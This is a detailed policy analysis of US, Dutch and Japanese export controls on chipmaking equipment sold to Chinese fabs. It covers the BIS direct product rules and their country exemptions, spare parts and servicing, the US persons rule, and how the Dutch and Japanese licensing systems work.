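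BIS presumes that every chip has passed through at least one qualifying tool, based on supply chain data showing how common US-origin and US-derived tools are in chip factories. In Red Flag 26, it tells sellers that a machine of the relevant type containing at least one chip probably meets the product scope. To rebut the presumption, a toolmaker would have to trace every chip in the machine to the fab that made it and the plant that packaged it. BIS offers a model certificate that suppliers can sign, but doesn't treat it as sufficient checking on its own.

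The agency's justification is that a machine can't work without its chips, and that the chips depend on American technology. It also argued that equipment already under comprehensive restrictions when it comes from the United States should also be controlled when it comes from elsewhere. That is a reasonable case for applying the same controls everywhere. But the chip test barely distinguishes one machine from another, because practically every modern fab machine contains chips. In practice, whether the two rules apply depends on the type of equipment, the buyer and, above all, the country the machine comes from.

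### The 33 exempted countries

BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries, 29 of them European. The others are Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. Most of the 33 make little chipmaking equipment, but the list includes the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Japan, where Tokyo Electron is based.

When BIS published the rules, it said it had exempted these countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, and "have the authority to control key SME items of concern". Neither reason fully explains the list. South Korea also belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement but isn't on the list, and a government with the authority to stop a sale may choose not to use it. BIS did not require the 33 countries to adopt US licensing policy or restrict the same Chinese companies to qualify for the exemption. A bill now before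 Congress, the MATCH Act, targets this exemption.

The exemption removes the licence requirement but, at least under the Footnote 5 rule, leaves US jurisdiction in place. A Japanese etcher containing a Taiwanese chip can be subject to the EAR and still need no US licence for shipment to a Footnote 5 fab. The better reading is that this holds even when the fab's Entity List entry covers "all items subject to the EAR". BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the section behind those entries, allows for exclusions and sets out separately which Footnote 5 shipments need a licence. BIS has also explained that the Footnote 5 rule doesn't generally apply to the exempted countries.

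An exporter with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can't use the exemption for advanced equipment under country-wide control, even if it ships from Japan. The same limit applies to equipment in class 3B993, which BIS created in December 2024. The class includes the older immersion machines, and BIS groups it with items essential for making advanced chips.

In BIS's *Part 742*, which contains the country-wide controls, the exemption applies only to machines caught by the destination rule or by the zero threshold that goes with it. A Japanese machine with 26 percent controlled US content is subject to the EAR for a different reason, so its maker has to follow the ordinary licence rules. That gives Japanese and Dutch toolmakers a good reason to keep controlled US content below 25 percent.

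The older direct product rules have no such list of countries. Under Footnotes 1 and 4, a seller needs permission to send a covered item from any country to a company marked with either footnote. The ordinary licence exceptions are available under Footnote 1, but none are available under Footnote 4. A still older rule covers certain foreign-made products of sensitive American technology when they go to China, among other places, and it also has no exemption based on the exporting country. A toolmaker in Tokyo or Veldhoven therefore still has to check which footnotes apply to the buyer and what technology went into the machine.

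### Plants in Korea, Malaysia and Israel

The five big toolmakers don't build everything at home. Lam Research, for example, has a large factory in Malaysia. Malaysia, Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not on the list of 33. The United States isn't either, which matters for American companies' plants abroad.

South Korea gets intermediate treatment because it belongs to Country Group A:5, BIS's list of close export control partners, which doesn't include Malaysia or Israel. The table shows when a seller needs a US licence to supply a Footnote 5 fab in China, assuming that only the December 2024 provisions bring the machine under the EAR and that the seller isn't Chinese-owned.

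| Where the machine ships from | Advanced equipment under country-wide control | Class 3B993 | Most other fab equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempted country, such as Japan | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes, unless Korea has equivalent controls | Yes, unless Korea has equivalent controls | No |
| Malaysia or Israel, parent company in an exempted country | Yes, unless the exporting country has equivalent controls | Yes | Apparently not |
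| Malaysia or Israel, parent company elsewhere, including the United States | Yes, unless the exporting country has equivalent controls | Yes | Yes |

For equipment under country-wide control, the exporting country's controls count as "equivalent" only if it has the item on its own control list and applies the same licence review policy as the United States. The 33 listed countries don't have to meet this standard.

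The table uses the word "apparently" because the rule is awkwardly drafted. For shipments from Malaysia or Israel, one paragraph imposes the wide licence requirement on an entity that "is headquartered or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered" outside the exempted countries. Another imposes the narrower requirement, for class 3B993 alone, on an entity whose headquarters or parent is inside them. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Japanese company could fit both descriptions, since it may have its own headquarters in Malaysia. The two paragraphs make more sense as alternatives if the ultimate parent's location determines which one applies, and BIS refers only to the ultimate parent in the matching rule for transfers within China. A careful company would ask BIS before relying on that reading.

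On either reading, an American toolmaker's Malaysian plant faces stricter rules than a Japanese toolmaker's plant in Japan. Before December 2024, the American company could supply a listed fab with a foreign-made machine from Malaysia without a US licence if the machine had no more than 25 percent controlled US content and fell under none of the older direct product rules. The Footnote 5 rule largely removed that option, but under US law Japanese and Dutch companies could still sell comparable machines from their home countries. The rule therefore did more to stop American companies from supplying listed fabs through foreign plants than to stop foreign companies from supplying them.

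If an unlisted fab resells a machine to a Footnote 5 fab within China, the resale can need a separate licence. But moving a machine from a Chinese warehouse to the fab that was always going to use it does not count as a new transfer.

BIS can also tell a company in an is-informed letter that particular foreign-made items are subject to the EAR under the direct product rules and need a licence. A letter like those about Hua Hong could therefore cover machines from an American company's plants abroad, and McGuire said such letters must cover those machines to have an effect.

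### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued a large new rule in November 2026, but it doesn't appear to have changed any of this for equipment. In its announcement, BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around restrictions on advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists its main changes:

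- a licence requirement for advanced computing items used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies;
- licence requirements for sending such items to more countries, including Malaysia;
- tighter conditions for foundries and packaging companies that want to show that a customer's chip isn't a controlled AI chip;
- the formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from January 2025.

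The change that the law firm describes as affecting the "fabrication" of advanced chips concerns the chips a foundry makes for its customers, not the machines it buys. Malaysia's new status also applies to advanced computing items and doesn't affect the treatment of an etcher built there.

The return of the Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended only until January 2027, could matter for equipment. The Footnote 5 rule would then cover an affiliate even if only one of its listed owners carried the footnote. If a Footnote 5 company owned 5 percent of a new fab and another listed company owned 45 percent, the fab would count as a Footnote 5 buyer. The exemption for the 33 countries would still apply.

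### Three shipments to the same fab

A hypothetical Chinese fab has an Entity List entry that covers all items subject to the EAR and carries Footnote 5 but no other footnote. The fab wants to buy a $20 million etcher, and three sellers offer one.

In this example, the etcher is general fab equipment that falls under neither country-wide control nor class 3B993. The Japanese and Malaysian versions are the same model, and each contains $3 million of controlled US content and a controller chip that a Taiwanese foundry made on American equipment. Neither contains a US-origin chip, and none of the older direct product rules applies.

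| Question | Etcher from Japan | Same etcher from Malaysia | Etcher from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| US origin or route? | No | No | Yes |
| Controlled US content above 25%? | No, 15% | No, 15% | Not relevant |
| Covered by the Footnote 5 rule? | Yes, through the chip | Yes, through the chip | Not relevant |
| Exporting country exempted? | Yes | No | Not relevant |
| US licence required? | No | Yes if the parent is American or Malaysian; apparently not if it is Japanese | Yes |

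The Japanese company can ship the machine without a US licence, but it may still need a licence under Japanese law.

Whether the Malaysian plant needs a licence depends on who owns it. If the parent is American, the plant needs one, even though the machine is identical to the Japanese one and has the same US content. If the parent is Japanese, the plant seems to need none. If the etcher were in class 3B993, the plant would need a licence whoever owned it, but the shipment from Japan would still need none.

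The American seller needs a licence regardless of which chips the etcher contains. Sending the machine to a dealer in Japan first would not remove this requirement, because a US-origin machine stays subject to the EAR and the exemption does not cover it.

Unless the fab's entry sets a different policy, BIS reviews applications case by case under section 744.11 when a foreign-made item that needs no licence under that section performs the same function. The American company could therefore argue in its application that the fab can buy an equivalent etcher from Japan, though BIS might still refuse.

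A few fabs can also receive general equipment without an individual licence. In December 2024 BIS created an exception for listed fabs that don't currently make advanced chips, provided their entries mention it. One company qualified at the start. A seller that uses the exception must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation and confirm each year that the equipment isn't making advanced chips. If our fab's entry doesn't mention the exception, the American seller must apply for a licence.

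## Spare parts, servicing and American staff

A Japanese etcher sold to a listed fab without a US licence will need spare parts and maintenance for as long as it runs. US law treats these separately from the original sale, so a replacement part from the United States or repair work by an American company can need a licence even if the machine didn't.

### What an installed machine needs

Fabs run their equipment around the clock, so any stoppage cuts output, as eeNews Europe's *Chip war turns to personnel* pointed out. Toolmakers typically keep staff on site to help operate the machines, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the October 2023 revision of the equipment rules. BIS counted their presence as a safeguard against diversion, so withdrawing them also weakens enforcement.

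The American Enterprise Institute says DUV immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. If a fab had 12 of these machines and spaced their services evenly, two would come due each month. If servicing were cut off and every machine stopped on the day it missed a service, the fab would lose half its immersion capacity in about three months and all of it in about six. The actual decline would probably be slower, since the fab's own engineers could do some of the work and might keep machines running past the due date. But a breakdown could stop a machine at once if nobody in China had the part.

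The closest thing to a real test came in October 2022 at the memory maker YMTC. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that within days of new US rules, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun withdrawing employees or were preparing to. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reported that dozens of technical staff were leaving and that suppliers had paused upgrades to installed machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*, YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could from its American suppliers.

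None of these accounts measured how much output YMTC lost, or how soon. The company survived, and three years later the House Select Committee on the CCP still described it as China's largest producer of NAND chips. But YMTC had spare parts in stock and could still use non-American suppliers, so its case is a poor guide to what would happen if a fab lost all foreign support at once.

### American parts

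When ASML ships a new machine with an American pump inside, the pump counts only as part of the machine's US content, and the machine may not need a US licence if that content is within the 25 percent de minimis limit. If ASML later sends the same pump as a replacement, the pump is a US-origin item in its own right and the de minimis rule does not apply. ASML then needs a US licence, whatever the pump's value, to deliver it to any fab whose Entity List entry covers all items subject to the EAR, even from a warehouse in the Netherlands. It also needs a licence to send such a fab foreign-made parts from a US warehouse.

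Some parts need a licence even when the fab isn't on the Entity List. Section 744.23 of the EAR, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the seller knows it will be used to make chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced-node chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses "facility" to mean a building, so a part for an older production line needs a licence if there is an advanced line in the same building. If the seller doesn't know what the building produces, it still needs a licence for items in the Control List's classes for chipmaking equipment and materials and the related software and technology. BIS excludes Footnote 5 entities from these two requirements, but their Entity List entries still apply.

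Section 744.23 also restricts supplies for making chipmaking equipment in China. BIS considers this necessary because domestic Chinese equipment would weaken its other controls. An exporter needs a licence to send any item on the Control List to China for that purpose. This affects a Japanese company that sells controlled American components to a Chinese toolmaker, and it can affect a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that has parts made in China. In 2023 BIS gave US and allied companies a temporary general licence for less sensitive items in such supply chains, initially until the end of 2025.

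BIS has said that this restriction does not cover replacement parts for finished machines. The table shows how the rules apply to an American pump that is not on the Control List.

| Where the pump goes | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Into an installed machine at an unlisted fab that makes only older chips | Usually not |
| Into an installed machine at an unlisted fab that makes advanced chips | Yes |
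| Into an installed machine at a listed fab whose entry covers all items | Yes |
| Into a new machine that an unlisted Chinese toolmaker is building | Usually not, but yes if the pump were on the Control List |

The controls can apply even earlier, when an American supplier ships a component to a foreign factory. If the supplier knows that the component is destined for a prohibited use in China, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for that first shipment. If the supplier ships without one, a later party can't rely on the de minimis rule for the item, so a toolmaker could lose the 25 percent threshold because of its supplier's violation. This probably happens rarely, because a supplier filling bulk orders for a factory in Tokyo or Veldhoven often won't know which machine a given component will go into.

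### American people and companies

The US persons rule, section 744.6 of the EAR, applies to people and companies regardless of where the goods come from. A US person is an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, anyone in the United States, or a company organised under US law. The rule originally covered support for weapons programmes and military intelligence. In October 2022 BIS extended it to advanced chips, reasoning that helping China make them could support weapons of mass destruction. One commenter objected that no ally had imposed a similar rule on its own citizens.

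The chip provisions in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* cover items that are not subject to the EAR. US persons need a licence to authorise a shipment of such an item, deliver it or service it if they know it is for making chips at a Chinese-owned fab that produces advanced chips. They also need a licence for chipmaking items for a Chinese-owned fab whose technology level they don't know, and for certain advanced equipment for any buyer in China. Clerical work, such as preparing invoices, does not require a licence.

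Within days of the October 2022 rule, ASML's US management told employees to stop serving, shipping to or supporting any customer in China until further notice. According to TechCentral, the instruction applied to American citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States. It was broader than the rule, which concerned only certain fabs, because ASML had not yet worked out which fabs those were.

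The rule did not cover ASML's non-American staff outside the United States. According to BNN Bloomberg (2022), finance chief Roger Dassen said ASML could keep shipping less sophisticated machines to China from Europe, and the company expected the indirect effect of the US measures to be about 5 percent of its order backlog. That figure covers the whole company's orders, so it doesn't show how Chinese fabs fared without ASML's American engineers.

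A year later BIS excluded individuals from the licence requirement if they work for companies based in the United States or in certain partner countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, as long as Chinese owners don't hold a majority. BIS wanted to avoid discouraging those companies from hiring Americans, and it expected allied governments to have or adopt suitable controls of their own. The exclusion covers only individuals, so US companies still need licences.

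| Who services the machine | Licence needed under the US persons rule? |
|---|---|
| A Dutch engineer who lives in the Netherlands and works for ASML | No |
| An American engineer who works for ASML in the Netherlands | No, since the 2023 exclusion |
| An American engineer who works for a Chinese toolmaker | Yes |
| A US-incorporated subsidiary of ASML | Yes |

The exclusion doesn't change the rules on goods. ASML's American engineer can adjust the machine, but ASML may need a licence for any American part the repair requires. BIS can also put pressure on foreign companies that the rule does not bind. When asked about shipments to Chinese equipment makers, it warned that it could add foreign persons to the Entity List for making such shipments or directing US persons to make them.

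### Machines that someone exported illegally

General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars people of any nationality from selling, using, financing or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. In the Applied Materials case, for example, a foreign repair company that knew a machine at SMIC came from one of the 56 unlawful shipments would need BIS's permission to work on it.

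The prohibition can also apply to a machine that left the Netherlands or Japan lawfully. Suppose ASML sells a machine to an unlisted Chinese fab, which resells it to a Footnote 5 fab without the required US licence. If ASML learns of the resale, its engineers can't service the machine without permission. Sellers normally don't know of such violations, so the prohibition affects few ordinary service visits.

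The select committee wants BIS to apply the prohibition much more widely. It proposed guidance stating that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired equipment or components in violation of export controls, or are likely to produce chips in violation of them. Foreign companies would then need licences to service equipment in those fabs. BIS could grant these licences where servicing protects the integrity of a controlled machine, and the committee thought this might be necessary for some lithography equipment.

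Such guidance would make it harder for a service company to claim ignorance, given how broadly the EAR define "knowledge". But a general warning about a fab is weak evidence about any particular machine in it, especially one the toolmaker itself delivered and has serviced since. The argument from illegal chips is weaker still. If SMIC makes chips for Huawei without a required licence, the violation concerns the chips and doesn't obviously mean that someone exported the lithography machine unlawfully.

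### ASML's applications for US licences

In 2023 and 2024 ASML applied several times for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. By the time the House Select Committee on the CCP saw the data, BIS had not approved or denied any of the applications, or returned any without action, so they were apparently still pending.

BIS didn't add SwaySure and SiEn to the Entity List until December 2024, so for nearly all of that period their listing can't have been the reason ASML applied for licences. ASML may have applied because of how the items were classified, or because of section 744.23, but the committee didn't identify the items. The committee took the applications as a sign that ASML was trying to use its US subsidiaries to meet the fabs' full maintenance needs. By applying, ASML was also seeking the permission that the law requires for controlled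 American items.

The lack of approval didn't settle whether ASML could service the two fabs. The committee acknowledged that the applications covered only what ASML wanted to send under US licences. ASML could still send Dutch parts and Dutch engineers from the Netherlands if Dutch law allowed it. It also has a repair centre in Beijing, though any American parts there remain subject to the EAR. Whether ASML could make a particular repair would have depended on which part had failed and where the replacement came from.

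In April 2024 the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold to Chinese customers before Dutch controls took effect that January (Fortune, *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines*, 2024). This suggests that ASML had considerable freedom to service such machines, since Washington would have had little reason to ask if US law already prevented the work.

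### Replacing American parts and staff

A foreign toolmaker can do without American staff fairly easily. ASML took its US employees off Chinese work with a single email, and since the 2023 exclusion it has had little need to keep individual Americans away from Chinese fabs. Its US subsidiaries remain restricted, so people and companies outside those subsidiaries have to make the decisions about advanced Chinese fabs. BIS has said that clerical staff who are only carrying out someone else's decision may refer business to non-US persons.

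Parts are harder to replace, although a toolmaker could reduce its need for US licences without redesigning a whole machine. It could do much of the routine servicing with non-American versions of the parts that wear out most often. Specialised components are the main difficulty because few companies make them. ASML, for example, buys its lenses and mirrors only from the German company Carl Zeiss SMT and has told investors that without them it would effectively have to stop doing business. An American supplier in a similar position would be just as hard to replace.

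Many companies and trade groups that commented on the October 2022 rules warned that foreign firms would "design out" American products, and some argued that the damage had already begun. They had a commercial interest in looser rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not name any companies or replaced parts in its summary of their comments. The comments are therefore better evidence of foreign firms' incentive to replace American products than of how far ASML or Tokyo Electron has done so.

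BIS tried to weaken that incentive. Under section 744.23, it presumes that it will deny licences for Chinese-owned fabs, but makes the same allowance for equivalent foreign-made items as under section 744.11. BIS is therefore more likely to license the American parts that are easiest to replace, though the delay and uncertainty of applying may still lead a toolmaker to buy elsewhere.

Even a machine with no American parts would probably fail the chip test in the December 2024 rules, so a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker would still need its country's exemption. The MATCH Act targets both that exemption and servicing.

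## What Dutch and Japanese law requires of suppliers

US law often requires no licence for a machine shipped from the Netherlands or Japan, which leaves the decision to the exporter's own government. Both governments keep lists of equipment that needs an export licence, so a compliance officer at ASML or Tokyo Electron would start with the type of machine. The governments consider the buyer mainly when they decide on an application. Neither equipment list depends on the US Entity List, so selling to a fab on the Entity List doesn't by itself break Dutch or Japanese law.

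### The EU regulation and the Dutch addition

Dutch export law builds on EU Regulation 2021/821, the dual-use regulation, which governs goods with both civilian and military uses. Its Annex I lists the items that need a licence to leave the EU. Member states handle the applications, and Article 9 lets each state require licences for further items for reasons of public security or human rights.

The Netherlands used that power for chipmaking equipment in 2023. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), or "regulation on advanced production equipment for semiconductors", appeared in the official gazette, the Staatscourant. Since 1 September 2023 it has prohibited exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. Moving goods within the EU doesn't count as export, so ASML can deliver an immersion machine to a fab in Germany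 without a licence.

ASML has to apply to Dutch customs for a licence to make a delivery to Shanghai, and name the final destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw it if the application contained errors, if the exporter broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy.

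The Dutch government has used its power to withdraw export licences. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the government had partly revoked a licence for shipping NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, affecting a small number of customers in China (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024).

### Which machines need a Dutch licence

Two measurements determine which DUV immersion machines the regulation covers. One is the smallest feature a machine can print, calculated using the standard resolution formula with k₁ fixed at 0.25.

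A machine meets this test if the result is 45 nm or less. The result is 35.7 nm for an immersion machine with a numerical aperture of 1.35 (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35) and 51.9 nm for the best dry machine, which has an aperture of 0.93. A dry machine using the same light cannot qualify because it would need an aperture of at least 1.07, and the aperture in air is always below 1.

The other measurement is overlay, which is how accurately the machine aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier. Overlay is a good indicator of what a fab could do with the machine, because a fab that splits one layer across several exposures has to align them with each other. In 2023 the Dutch government set the limit at 1.50 nm, which covered the NXT:2000i and later models. In September 2024 the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), an amendment published in the Staatscourant,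 added machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm.

| Lithography machine | Overlay | Licence needed for China? | Where the rule is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Not relevant | Yes, and the government has not allowed sales | EU list |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | 1.50 nm or better | Yes, since 1 September 2023 | EU list |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | Yes, since 7 September 2024 | Dutch regulation |
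| Less accurate immersion machines | Above 2.40 nm | Not under these rules | None |
| Dry DUV | Not relevant | Not under these rules | None |

From the start, the regulation also covered some machines that deposit very thin films, a speciality of another Dutch company, ASM International. A further amendment, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025 and added more deposition machines, some cleaning machines, inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller, and software for optimising the patterns on DUV masks. It also added equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1 percent or more, so a Chinese fab can't get around the limit on new machines by having ASML speed up its old ones unless ASML has a licence. ASML expected the amendment to have no effect on its business,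 according to Reuters' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment*.

The European Commission's update of Annex I took over part of the Dutch list on 15 November 2025. According to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), the EU list now includes immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better and several types of deposition equipment. Little changed for Dutch exporters, because customs converted their licences automatically, but exporting this equipment from anywhere in the EU now requires a licence. The NXT:1970i and 1980i and most of the April 2025 additions are still controlled only under the Dutch regulation.

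### The NXT:1970i and 1980i

For almost a year, ASML needed US permission to ship some Dutch machines and Dutch permission to ship others. The first Dutch controls, in September 2023, did not cover the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The United States restricted both models in October 2023, arguing that they contained some American parts, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*.

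After talks with US officials, ASML said that the new American rule applied to these machines only if they were going to "a limited number of advanced production facilities" in China. ASML could still ship an NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab making 28 nm chips without a licence from either government, but it needed a BIS licence to ship one to an advanced logic fab.

XM reported that ASML struggled to keep up with the two sets of requirements and that members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty. The US rule didn't apply if the exporting country had the machine on its own control list. The US Commerce Department updated its rules on 5 September 2024. The Dutch government published its amendment on 6 September, and it took effect on 7 September. ASML announced in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) that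 it would now apply to the Dutch government for licenses to export both models.

The transfer broadened the licence requirement, because the American rule had applied to certain advanced fabs and the Dutch one applies to every buyer outside the EU. It didn't necessarily make the machines harder to buy. ASML called it a "technical change" and expected no effect on its financial outlook, which suggests that it expected most of its Chinese customers to get licences. The Dutch government expected nine extra applications at first and five a year after that, which is very few for such popular machines unless one licence can cover many of them.

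Sales to other Chinese fabs continued. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP still described the older immersion machines as off limits only to specific Chinese companies. It also found that most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to China, but that figure covers the whole year, so it can't show what changed after the Dutch took over licensing. Since 7 September 2024, Dutch law has allowed ASML to sell an NXT:1980i to a Chinese fab if it holds a licence that covers the sale.

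### How The Hague decides

The Dutch Foreign Ministry considers each licence application on its own merits, according to written answers published by the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025). It looks at the exporter, the goods, the end user, the destination and the stated end use, and refuses a licence if it sees a risk that the end use would harm Dutch interests, including security. Dutch law contains no presumption of denial for China.

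An individual licence covers a specific transaction, while a global licence covers one or more types of goods and can extend to several buyers. Some global licences list no buyers, and the exporter must then check them itself under an approved compliance programme. The ministry excludes military end users from these licences. In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 global licences for China.

Between October 2020 and October 2025 the ministry granted 740 dual-use licences for China, a figure that includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Because the figure covers all dual-use goods and the ministry doesn't disclose how many applications it refused, nobody outside the government can calculate an approval rate like the one for American sales to SMIC, or tell which Chinese fabs the ministry has refused to license sales to.

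The Netherlands has no general equivalent of the Entity List, though companies must still comply with EU sanctions. Goods outside the control lists can go to China without a licence unless the government imposes an ad hoc licence requirement on a particular transaction, much as BIS does with an is-informed letter. The ministry refuses to discuss individual cases, so an outsider who finds a sale of unlisted equipment can't be sure whether such a requirement applied.

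Suspected military use doesn't automatically trigger a licence requirement. The EU regulation's rule on unlisted goods with a military end use applies only if the destination is under an arms embargo that meets the regulation's definition. The EU's embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, and the ministry considers that it doesn't meet that definition. A Dutch company that suspects a Chinese customer of military use therefore has no duty to report it, although the ministry says companies often do. Companies do have to report signs that goods could be used for weapons of mass destruction.

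The Dutch government cites national security as the reason for the controls. It argued in its explanation of the 2023 Staatscourant rule that chips made with this equipment could contribute to advanced weapons and that it needed to check the end user in advance. Announcing the 2024 expansion, trade minister Reinette Klever said that technological advances had increased the risks and that the country's leading position carried responsibilities. The government also stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would assess applications case by case, "so this is not an export ban".

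Her successor, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, set out the objection to copying US policy in answers to parliament, published as *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). He called the Dutch approach "surgical" and said it was neutral between countries, as the EU regulation requires. He added that each country is responsible for its own export controls and that the government opposes extraterritorial laws. In November 2026 he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026).

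The claim of neutrality accurately describes the legal text. But Reuters reported that the Netherlands introduced its first rules under US pressure to limit shipments to China. Dutch ministers decline to discuss their talks with the US government. US pressure may explain the timing of the controls, but it has not led the Netherlands to adopt the US list of buyers.

### Parts and servicing from the Netherlands

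Dutch law also controls much of what ASML needs to work on machines already in China. Klever told parliament in October 2024 that the licence requirement covers specially designed parts, software and technology for the listed equipment. She confirmed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2024) that it has covered parts for the older immersion machines since September 2024. ASML may therefore need a licence for a spare part even if it delivered the machine without a licence years earlier.

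In November 2025 Nieuwsuur asked the ministry for a yes or no answer on whether any company servicing covered equipment needs a licence. The ministry referred to an earlier answer, that the controls had included exports for maintenance since 2023. Those exports clearly include specially designed parts, software and technical documents. It is less clear whether an engineer who brings only ordinary spares needs a licence, though the regulation also lists technology required for using the machines, which could include know-how the engineer passes on to the fab's staff.

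Generic parts don't need a licence. Nieuwsuur reported that in 2024 ASML supplied five Chinese organisations with links to the defence industry. They included two chipmakers, SiEn in Qingdao and SMIC's Beijing company, and the 24th Research Institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. The institute's brochures describe it as the home of China's only national laboratory for military chips, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. ASML wouldn't discuss customers, but in its answers to Nieuwsuur (2025) it said that the items on Nieuwsuur's list were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence, and that it was the government's job to decide who may buy its products.

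The ministry had earlier called deliveries to China's defence industry undesirable. When asked how these could have gone ahead, it said that export controls don't restrict goods outside the lists. Experts consulted by the programme considered the parts crucial to the machines. The ministry replied that a part can be necessary without being strategic, and that controls don't work on parts that are easy to buy elsewhere. That is a fair argument if the parts are easy to buy, but neither ASML nor the ministry identified them.

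Nieuwsuur also reported that the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy received a DUV machine in 2024, and inferred that the ministry must have licensed it because DUV machines are under export control. That doesn't follow for every DUV machine, because the lithography entries exclude dry models and didn't cover the NXT:1970i and 1980i until September 2024. The ministry declined to comment.

### Japan's equipment list

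Japan controls these exports under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Article 48 covers goods and Article 25 covers technology, and exporters of specified items need approval from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*. The Act itself does not list specific machines. A cabinet order lists the controlled categories and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical details, according to another law firm, Anderson Mori & Tomotsune.

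In 2023 METI amended the ordinance to add 23 types of chipmaking equipment. It announced the plan in March and issued the final text on 23 May, and the amendment took effect on 23 July. The types include equipment for cleaning, film formation, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection, and some relate to EUV or stacked memory, according to the trade publication DIGITIMES. Japan defines each type by the technology a machine uses or by its performance, according to the translation in *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

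The licence requirement applies to all destinations. METI offers a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but not for China. A Japanese toolmaker needs a licence to sell a listed machine to any Chinese fab, whether or not the fab is on an American list. The equipment list doesn't cover a machine that falls just short of the technical thresholds.

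METI added advanced semiconductor and quantum computing items to the list on 28 May 2025, according to the compliance software company TIMEWELL.

The government justified the 2023 additions on general grounds of international peace and security, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023). The minister at the time, Yasunori Nishimura, said Japan had no specific country in mind. Outside observers disagreed, and DIGITIMES reported the view that the move followed the US restrictions on China. As in the Netherlands, the neutral wording leaves the ministry free to approve sales to Chinese fabs.

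Fear of Chinese retaliation is another likely reason for caution. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary on the MATCH Act, reports that both Japan and the Netherlands have tried to minimise retaliation while taking significant and "often discreet" steps to restrict supplies and servicing for advanced Chinese fabs. If so, both governments may be stricter in practice than their published rules suggest.

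The Dutch regulation of 2023 applied specifically to equipment that was not on the EU list, which largely follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the same CSIS commentary goes too far when it argues that neither government can control items outside Wassenaar. Both governments can also add machines to their lists quickly if they want to, and they don't always need the "intensive legislative input" that CSIS describes. Japan added its 23 items by ministerial ordinance, and the Dutch amendment of September 2024 took effect the day after publication. Adopting American rules on named buyers would be a bigger change, especially for the Netherlands, because the EU regulation takes a case-by-case approach.

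### Japan's end-user list and catch-all rules

Japan's METI publishes a list of foreign organisations called the End User List. It works quite differently from the US Entity List, and METI states that it "is not an embargo list". It began in 2002 as a guide to organisations that might be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction or missiles. METI added 42 entities in February 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Updates regarding export controls and sanctions against the Russian Federation etc*, and later expanded the list to also cover conventional weapons.

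If the user of an export is on the Japanese list, the exporter must apply for a licence unless the goods clearly won't be used to develop weapons, even if the goods aren't on the equipment list. For example, if a listed organisation orders an ordinary cleaning machine for a line that makes chips for household appliances, the exporter could ship it without a licence if it were evident that the machine would serve only that line, but would have to apply if there were any real doubt. Helping China make advanced chips is not in itself a ground for listing a company, so a fab on the US Entity List may well not be on the Japanese one.

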